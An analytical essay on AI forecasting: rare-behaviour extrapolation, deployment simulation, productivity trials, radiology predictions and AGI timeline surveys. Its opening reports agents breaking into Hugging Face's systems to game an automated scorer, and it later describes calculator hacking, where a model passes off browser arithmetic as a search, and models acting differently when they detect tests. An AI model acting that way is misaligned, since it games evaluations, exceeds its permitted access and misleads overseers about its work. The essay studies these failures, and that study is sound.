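Like the good physician in Klein's account, OpenAI's staff noticed that something was odd, but they had no earlier cases to help them interpret it, and the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not know about the message board or grasp its importance. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But its researchers improved the monitors using lessons from this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence of how well they would catch a different one.

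The behaviour was hard to explain even afterwards. OpenAI names cheating by looking up solutions as a primary driver. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they could already produce the correct answers and wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had found them. METR's team had six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools, which it calls often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. To predict the attack, someone would have had to foresee both the agents' mistake about the scorer and their ability to act on it.

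After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would attack outside systems while doing these tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. A rate of misbehavior measured in one setting may therefore be a poor forecast for another.

### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

Developers can forecast some behaviour they have never seen when the setting stays the same. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a model's replies vary when someone sends the same query repeatedly. A query that fails to produce a harmful reply today might do so once in a million attempts. They call the chance of a harmful reply the query's elicitation probability, p. An ordinary test records one reply per query, so it would score a query as safe whether p were one in a thousand or one in a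 million.

Their method has four steps. They take a sample of queries like those that users will send, and estimate p for each. They then convert each p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. Next they take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, and a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect the top of the ranking to follow such a line. Finally, they extend the line. The worst query out of n should score about as high as the level that only 1/n of queries exceed, which is

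Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

and they convert that score back into a probability with p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst query in 100 produces a harmful reply once in a million attempts, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10,000. Extending the line through those two points gives a rate of about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. A developer who had sent each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have seen no harmful replies. Seismologists extrapolate similarly from small earthquakes to large ones.

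Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries seeking instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was about fiftyfold, compared with about 250-fold for a simpler statistical method. The 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must therefore have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms, but they matter to a developer who cares about tiny probabilities. The method usually erred on the safe side, underestimating the risk 34% of the time.

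In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the average error fell to about 1.5-fold. They also forecast how often a model given varying instructions would choose a misaligned option, such as gaining power, in multiple-choice questions. These forecasts missed by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points when no sampled instruction had made the misaligned option the more likely choice, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

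These tests covered at most 500,000 queries. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions, but they have not tested this, and the earthquake relation shows that such a line can stop holding at the extreme. They also assumed that users would send the same kinds of queries as the sample contained, but people trying to misuse a model will change their approach when one fails. The method also requires someone to specify the behaviour in advance. A developer could have used it in 2025 to forecast how often a model would explain a poison, but not to forecast emergent misalignment, because nobody had thought to look for it.

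### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tried to make the test resemble real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an older model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The researchers used these rates as forecasts and, after the new model's release, applied the same grading to its real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They fixed their forecasts for the latest model, GPT-5.4, before looking at the results, but used a method they had improved after its release.

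OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that a typical forecast of the rate of forbidden content was off by a factor of 1.5. Among the kinds of forbidden content whose rates changed by at least that much, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before.

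For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with a much simpler forecast that was harder to beat, which assumed that every kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been in the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds and no better overall. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but nobody knows before a release which kinds those will be. It was closer for only three of the other nine, since a forecast of no change is hard to beat when little changes.

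The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and calculated that with a perfect match the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They can probably fix much of the mismatch. They also found that the simulation would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. This is encouraging because nobody had to know what to look for, but it is a single, fairly common behaviour, and they checked only after the release.

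Models can often tell when they are being given an ordinary test, and may behave differently as a result. Replaying real conversations also reduces this problem. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly all of the traditional tests. Outside researchers can use a version of the method with a public collection of older chats in place of OpenAI's private data, though this raised the average error from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold.

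The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for the imbalance. This would help with rare failures in familiar situations, but not much with an incident like the one in July 2026, because the old conversations don't include hundreds of agents working together, and a simulation that replays one reply at a time gives agents no chance to start doing so.

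## Predicting effects on work and society

A company can learn something about how its released model behaves by reading the model's replies. The model's effect on jobs is harder to observe because it also depends on who uses the model, who checks the work, what regulators allow and whether customers want more of the product. It often takes years to learn what the effect was, and people may then disagree about what caused it.

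### The trial of experienced programmers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of how AI tools affect programming speed (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took an average of two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

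Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts, some of them from leading AI companies, to forecast the result. The experts received details of the trial's design and the projects involved.

| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Programmers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| Economists | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Programmers, after the trial | 20% less |
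| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, while the machine learning experts expected 62. The experts had only a modest incentive to be accurate. Most could earn up to $50, and an expert who expected 38% less time would still have received about $20 under the payment formula.

The measured effect is the average time with AI divided by the average time without it, minus 1. A simple comparison of averages gives a slowdown of 34%, but the tasks that the coin assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this by fitting

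log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F

T is the time a task took, F is the programmer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI is 1 if the programmer could use it and 0 otherwise. The effect is e^β − 1, or 19% more time. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown may have been slight, but even the interval's lower end is far from the forecasts.

In their own forecasts, the programmers could tell long tasks from short ones. Forecast and actual times had a correlation of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. They also had some idea of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time, and the slowdown grew as their expectations fell. But they expected AI to save time on average, and it slowed them down.

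The difference probably comes from the feedback programmers get. Over the years they get good at estimating how long tasks will take, because they see how long each one took. But they don't find out how long the same task would have taken with the other method, so they can use AI for months without seeing the comparison that would correct a mistaken belief about how much time it saves. The participants had used AI on about half their tasks and still thought it had saved them 20% of their time. They may have been judging by how easy the work felt, since some said that working with AI took less effort. However, Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explained the slowdown.

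Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes. The programmers were too optimistic about AI and knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complicated, the AI tools lacked unwritten knowledge about them, and the tools were unreliable enough that programmers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions. Most of these causes concern the programmers and their projects. A researcher could know exactly how well Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on benchmarks and still know little about maintaining a project with a million lines of code.

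### What the follow-up changed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI reduced the time taken by 18% for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for new ones.

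Becker and colleagues warned that these figures were unreliable because people had become reluctant to work without AI. Some programmers refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose, for example, that a programmer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and that AI saves 60% of the time on half of them and 10% on the other half. The true saving is 35%, but if the programmer submits only the second half, the measured saving will be 10%.

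METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people. One participant finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Others ran an AI agent on one task while working on another, and found it hard to say how long each had taken.

Judging by the follow-up, AI was probably speeding up experienced programmers by early 2026, though Becker and colleagues base this belief largely on conversations with participants. The follow-up does not overturn the 2025 result, which concerned older tools, or show that the experts were right, since they had forecast the effect of those older tools. The experts may have had a sound idea of what AI would do and been a year or two early, but two trials, one of them unreliable, are not enough to tell this apart from a poor guess that came true only because the tools improved.

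The people who gain most from AI are the least willing to give it up for an experiment, so trials that require people to work without AI become less reliable as the tools improve. In May 2026, METR (2026) tried a survey instead, asking people how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. METR called surveys "flawed but useful". One flaw is that people can misjudge AI's effect on their own work. In METR's first trial, people who had just finished the work misjudged whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

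Researchers can also give everyone the same task, which stops people from choosing convenient ones. In METR's early research note *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the study did not include a comparison with unaided work, and the task had a clear numerical score, unlike much of what programmers do.

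### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind modern image recognition, told an audience that "people should stop training radiologists now." The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the two prominent AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected. *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* gives a slightly paraphrased version of the remark that includes his reasons. He thought it completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years because it could get much more experience. He said it might take ten, but that there were already plenty of radiologists. In an interview quoted on AuntMinnie, a website for radiologists, he gave the same time frame and compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down.

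Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosing images from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice depended on many things outside it.

The prediction was right about the direction of progress, since deep learning now detects particular conditions well, but it overestimated how much of the reading AI could soon do. Gans cites an article by Deena Mousa, who explains that most radiology models look for a single finding in a single type of image, such as nodules in a chest scan. To cover even a modest part of a day's work, a radiologist would need dozens of models and would have to know which to use. Gans adds that reliable models need millions of well-labelled images, which do not exist for many conditions.

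The advice fared worse. Diagnosis takes up only about a third of radiologists' time, and they spend the rest supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, teaching and adjusting procedures. If AI did all the diagnosis and nothing else changed, hospitals would still need two thirds of their radiologists. They would need all of them if the number of scans rose by half, which is possible if faster reading makes scans cheaper. Regulation and insurance also slow the change. A company that retrains an approved model needs new approval, and insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one fault could harm many patients.

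American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000, more than 48% above the 2015 average, though inflation accounts for a good part of the rise.

Hinton's advice also depended on a much longer forecast than his prediction did. Someone who began training in 2016 would have qualified in the early 2020s and could expect to work for decades. If US programmes, with roughly a thousand places a year, had closed in 2016, the country would by now have lost about 10,000 new radiologists, and it could not have replaced them quickly when the forecast failed.

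Hinton has since accepted that he was wrong. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he told the New York Times that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and misjudged the speed of change. He now thinks that AI makes radiologists more efficient and accurate. In a later talk, summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he said he had underestimated the timeline by about a factor of three, which would extend his prediction from five years to fifteen, or 2031.

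Hinton's forecast about radiologists may have failed because he overlooked most of their job, in which case better image reading would not have made it correct. Or he may only have been too early, and radiologists could still be replaced. Their employment in 2025 is compatible with both explanations, so a forecaster can't tell which belief to change, even though the forecast had clearly failed after nine years.

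Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. Since their job looked especially exposed to AI and they are thriving, he thinks people should be more confident that AI will not displace workers elsewhere. Whether that follows depends on why radiologists are thriving. Having a variety of tasks might also protect many other occupations, but approval rules and narrow software protect radiologists only while they last, and other occupations may have neither.

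Hinton's remark is also famous largely because its prediction was wrong. It shows that an outstanding researcher can move from a question he knows to one he does not without becoming less confident, but we cannot infer from one well-known miss how often researchers make that mistake.

### Code written and software released

Programmers leave unusually detailed records of their work, which should make AI's effects on programming easier to measure than its effects on radiology. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used the records of more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compared each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier.

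One study measured output at several stages of software production. A programmer writes lines of code, groups related changes into a commit, and opens a pull request to ask colleagues to accept the work. A release is a finished version for users. Tools that complete code as people type raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work independently brought it to 180%. But the number of projects people worked on rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%. For the agents that work alongside the programmer, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

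Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. The numbers they estimate from code-completion tools give, in the standard form of such a function,

Y = (0.75·X^(−3) + 0.25·H^(−3))^(−1/3)

X is the input from the previous stage, H is human effort at this stage and Y is this stage's output, all set to 1 before AI is introduced. Code completion raised lines of code by 228%, so X is 3.28. If H stays at 1, Y is about 1.54, close to the 51% increase in files changed that Demirer and colleagues found. Repeating the calculation through the last stage gives a 9% increase in releases, and they found 10%. Unlimited code could raise the next stage's output by at most 59%, because that stage still needs human effort.

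The model fits well, but this is not very strong evidence for it, since Demirer and colleagues chose two numbers to match five results. They also call the model highly stylised. Agents do better than it predicts at the middle stages, probably because they take over some of the later work as well as writing the code. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI moves further along the process.

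A study of more than 700 software companies found the same bottleneck. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found that lines of code rose by 30% after the companies introduced AI agents, but the rate at which teams completed planned tasks and features showed no statistically significant change. Reviewers asked for changes nearly twice as often. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, reports from the same study that the average time from submitting code to merging it rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days.

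More releases also do not necessarily mean that people use more software. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the growth in 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps together received roughly the same number of ratings in their first three months, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be poor, or users may not have found them, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

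A researcher who predicted in 2022 that AI would greatly increase both the amount of code people write and the amount of useful software has so far been right only about the code, at least for the software that Demirer and colleagues could observe. They had no good measure of quality and no data on software that companies build for their own use. Many people make only vague predictions about "productivity", which they can later judge by either commits or releases.

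The feedback is even less clear because people often adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy, so their output would have risen anyway. Demirer and colleagues checked this with Docker, a programming tool without AI. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% for people who adopted AI agents that work alongside them. So most of the AI effect is probably real, but a researcher watching one team could not make this correction. Estimates for the whole economy are smaller. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%.

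Effects on employment are harder to isolate. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that annual growth in coders' employment was about 3 percent lower than before ChatGPT appeared, but warned that they had not accounted for every other cause. Chen and Stratton could not link AI to significant changes in total employment at the companies they studied. Someone who predicted in 2022 that programmers would lose their jobs to AI still cannot say with much confidence whether that has happened.

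### Would other experts have done better?

Machine learning researchers have a fair defence in the METR trial. The economists, who study productivity for a living, made a forecast that was a percentage point worse. If neither group could answer the question, perhaps nobody could have, and there is no reason to blame the researchers.

This is partly right. Researchers can have fractionated expertise without being worse than other people at the tasks they do badly. Their skill with models only has to be no help there, and the tie suggests that it wasn't. But the tie is weak evidence about how the two groups compare in general, because all 88 forecasts concerned one result, and people who rely on the same evidence tend to be wrong together. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which AI made programmers 56% and 21% faster on set tasks, and the experts' forecasts fall almost exactly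 halfway between those figures. Nobody knows whether the experts reasoned from these figures. If they did, they were using the obvious evidence, but it came from a different kind of work. In the experiment with the larger effect, people built a very basic web server, a task that probably appeared many times in the AI models' training data.

The programmers did know which tasks AI would help with most, so valid cues existed. But nobody had practiced on questions with a known answer, and such practice is expensive. At $150 an hour, paying programmers for 246 two-hour tasks cost about $74,000 and produced one overall result. By the time METR tried to produce another, programmers had changed how they worked, and the method no longer gave a reliable answer. Even forecasters of benchmark scores, who get several results a year, have trouble learning much from them.

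Gans's experience suggests that studying the job matters more than belonging to the right discipline. He is an economist, and he found Hinton's argument compelling when he heard it. While working on their book *Prediction Machines*, he and his co-authors later looked into what radiologists do and identified five roles that people would keep for at least the short and medium term, including choosing which image to take and overruling the machine. Gans is assessing his own work here, and the book left open whether radiologists would fill those roles and did not forecast record vacancies. But anyone could have learned about these roles in 2016 by asking radiologists how they spent the day, even if Hinton would have had good reason to discount their opinions on whether the job was safe.

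## Dates for human-level AI and the speed of progress after it

A forecast about radiologists may take ten years to fail, but anyone can then check it by looking up how many radiologists there are. People who forecast when AI will match humans at everything will see at most one outcome, and they will have no second case in which to use what they learned from it.

Researchers ask when AI will match people across the whole range of work, and how fast it will improve once it can do AI research itself. The second question is the dispute about the speed of takeoff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, gives two definitions of that speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and calls a takeoff fast if this takes minutes to days, moderate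 if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. World output now takes more than twenty years to double, so even his slow takeoff would be far faster than current growth. Two researchers who use different definitions can therefore disagree about whether a takeoff is slow while expecting the same events.

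Machines have overtaken people at single tasks, such as chess, but no machine has done so at every task or taken over all the research that improves it. Researchers can observe many possible cues, including the growth of compute and the length of the tasks that models complete, but nobody has been able to check any of them against the outcome.

### The argument from the psychology of expertise

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, asked whether experts should be good at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. They compared the task with the conditions for skill set out by Shanteau and by Kahneman and Klein. The only condition that clearly favoured AI forecasters was that people expect and tolerate some errors. Most forecasters would never get feedback on their dates.

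Armstrong and Sotala thought experts could improve their chances by splitting the problem into parts, building explicit models and publishing interim predictions. They also distinguished "grind", meaning progress that comes from a lot of work and money, from progress that depends on a new insight. People forecast grind fairly well. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, averages out the efforts of many engineers, and release dates for video games are often too optimistic but rarely absurd. By contrast, mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who forecasts that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed is treating AI as pure grind, and so has to show that it needs no new insights. Many forecasters skipped that step, although progress in AI has come from better methods as well as from more compute.

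Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 dated predictions made since 1950, which Armstrong had reduced to one year each, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, so many of the forecasters must be badly wrong. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of its expected end. They found more support for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Their best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and just like predictions that had already failed.

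### A misread column

The comparison of experts with non-experts came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public dataset has no column recording who is an expert. It does record how each person arrived at a date, and one of the categories is "expert authority". This seems to cover both experts who offered only their intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. The 62 predictions with that label and the 33 without it match the numbers of expert and non-expert predictions that Armstrong and Sotala had reported. Both researchers accepted the correction.

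The "non-expert" group therefore included experts who had given reasons for their dates. Five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups because they had made several predictions and explained only some of them.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions into four better-defined groups, and warned that the data were very sparse:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
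|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups seem to differ, but that doesn't show that any of them is accurate. People who think human-level AI is near are more likely to choose to work on it, so the first group may have been optimistic before gaining its expertise.

The comparison with failed predictions has a separate problem. Only 15 of the predictions had failed by 2012, and a prediction could fail by then only if its date was fairly close to when it was made. A prediction made in 1970 that AI was a hundred years away could not have failed by then. The failed predictions were therefore bound to be mostly short-range.

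Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical argument still holds, since it never depended on the spreadsheet. But Sarma and colleagues repeated the mistaken finding in April 2026, ten years after Grace's correction, in a passage on why nobody can tell whether forecasts of human-level AI are well calibrated. They disclose that language models wrote most of the draft and that people checked the facts. Checking the quotation would not have revealed the error, because the 2012 paper does contain those words.

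### Two wordings of nearly the same question

Grace also leads a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts, which began with the 2016 survey that Rethink Priorities later scored. For the third, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 who had recently published at one of six leading venues. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

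Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. The researchers' answers were nevertheless decades apart. AI Impacts took a fourth survey in December 2024 and released it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives its dates, which are a little closer together:

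| Survey | Even chance of machines doing every task | Even chance of machines doing every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap exists. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common type they named was computer and mathematical work. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have answered about adoption despite the instruction not to. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe the date for occupations as requiring "economic deployment".

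The way the question was asked also affected the answers, as it had in 2016. Grace and colleagues asked half the researchers how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half for the chance in certain future years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For machines that can do every task, the date with a 50% chance was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. To get the published date of 2047, they fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged all the curves, giving the two formats equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

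Nobody can check the accuracy of these forecasts yet, but they are inconsistent, because the answers change with the wording of the question. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain will give a 30% chance of a dry day, however the question is put. Grace and colleagues accept that such large effects of wording suggest that the combined answers are not an accurate guide, but they still think AI researchers are among the best-placed people to make an informed guess. That may be true, but researchers may still be poorly placed to answer this question. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, much less time than they were being asked to look ahead.

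The researchers' forecast date for AI that can do every task moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT, and then another five. New evidence should change forecasts, but if forecasters already use the evidence they have, the next change should be as likely to make the date later as earlier. Three moves in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in four, so this is only weak evidence that the researchers have been slow to update their forecasts.

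The median date also depends on who answers. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 among people who took the AI Digest's survey at about the same time as the fourth AI Impacts survey. The AI Digest's survey asked only about cognitive tasks, which explains some of the difference. Its respondents had also sought out a survey on AI progress, whereas AI Impacts emailed published researchers, and about one in ten responded. The AI Impacts sample probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find researchers.

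### When AI does the research

The argument for a fast takeoff is that better AI does better research, which produces better AI. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI already does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that doubling its efficiency doubles the amount of research it does each day. Suppose also that each doubling takes k times as much research as the one before. If the first doubling takes T years, doubling number n takes

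tₙ = T·(k/2)^(n−1)

If k is below 2, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and if k is above 2, each takes longer. With T at one year, ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, take about 3.8 years if k is 1.5 and about 33 years if k is 2.5. This formula magnifies small errors in k, unlike the one researchers used to forecast training loss. Ten doublings take 6.5 years if k is 1.8 and 16 years if it is 2.2.

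Researchers can try to estimate k from past progress, but people did most of that research, and the number of researchers and the amount of compute were both growing at the time. The estimate would also have to hold for research done entirely by machines, which has never existed.

The formula also leaves out the time that experiments take. If half the time in a research project is spent waiting for training runs, and AI makes everything else ten times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 times as long, a speed-up of about 1.8. Even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace unless they could learn the same things from smaller experiments.

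Sarma and colleagues describe three positions on takeoff, which correspond roughly to different beliefs about such numbers. People who expect a rapid takeoff think the loop could compress years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a company before outsiders notice. People who expect a gradual one think AI will speed up research slightly, then modestly, then a great deal, with visible effects at each stage. Others expect shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight to keep progress slow even after AI does all the research. Tom Davidson's 2023 model often produces a takeoff of a few years. But Sarma and colleagues point out that its output depends mainly on uncertain assumptions about how much research AI can automate and how fast, and that no independent group has systematically tried to replicate it.

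Scott Alexander, a co-author of the best-known scenario of a fast takeoff, *AI 2027*, is just as cautious. He writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that he doesn't know how fast AI will improve itself and doesn't think anyone else does either. Nobody has seen what happens when there is far more research talent than compute, and he thinks progress could fizzle out or shoot up.

AI researchers' forecasts of how fast technology will progress after human-level AI have hardly changed. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become explosive within two years of machines being able to do every task, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. The answers probably stayed the same because nothing researchers learned in those seven years had much bearing on the question, rather than because they already knew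 the answer.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

A median forecast shows little about the reasons behind it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Most expected AI to progress from a coding assistant to a collaborator and then to a system that carries out whole research projects. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself, although 16 of the interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. The most common limit mentioned was compute, which came up in 11 interviews.

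Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought that steady improvement would be enough to automate AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. To explain the difference, one researcher who had left a leading company said that people inside the companies had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. Academics said that their own culture rewards scepticism and that the companies have investors to impress.

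If the company researchers are right about their advantage, they have had feedback that academics lack. They have watched models improve over several years and do specific things that people had claimed they could not. That gave them practice at judging the next model, but not at judging a loop in which models do the research. The same pattern could also arise without any difference in knowledge, because believers are more likely to join those companies, as some interviewees noted. The interviews can't separate these explanations. Field and colleagues did not choose people at random, only 25 of the 182 they invited agreed to take part, and they used an AI model to sort the answers into the categories they compared.

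In 15 interviews, people distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with ideas, and they often expected the latter to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part would be telling good ideas from bad ones. Human researchers get little useful feedback on this, so they have few reliable judgments for a model to learn from.

Field and colleagues also asked what evidence would change people's minds, which made some of the forecasts easier to test. One company researcher suggested tracking METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete and working out when they would reach 40 hours, perhaps after another five doublings. METR had measured one doubling every seven months since 2019. At that rate, five doublings from September 2025 would take until the summer of 2028, and at twice that rate, until early 2027.

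### What people can check now

A takeoff scenario starts with claims about the next year or two, which people can test. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows AI companies from the systems of that time until they automate their own research. By late 2025, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his own forecast from about 2027 to about 2030, evidently in response to what had happened since publication.

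People with very different long-range views can agree about the near term. On the AI Digest's questions about 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The same forecasters expected human-level AI by 2030, but Epoch AI found that those with earlier dates were no more accurate about 2025 than those with later ones. The 2025 results therefore give no reason to prefer the view of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027* whose median date was about 2031, to that of Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize and argues that human-level AI is several decades away.

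The results since then favour the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most and AI experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and reading their "in six months" as six to 18 months would have given good forecasts. Todd counts his own forecasts among those that were too slow. However, the comparison covers only one period, and someone who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate whenever progress is rapid. It also covers only the pace before AI takes over the research, while the dispute about takeoff is over whether that pace will change afterwards.

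The most direct evidence comes from the companies' own records, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) collects several of their figures. Anthropic rates its research work on a six-step scale, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), and estimates that over 90% of the work is at AL3 ("AI collaborates") or above. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. In November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for every human workday.

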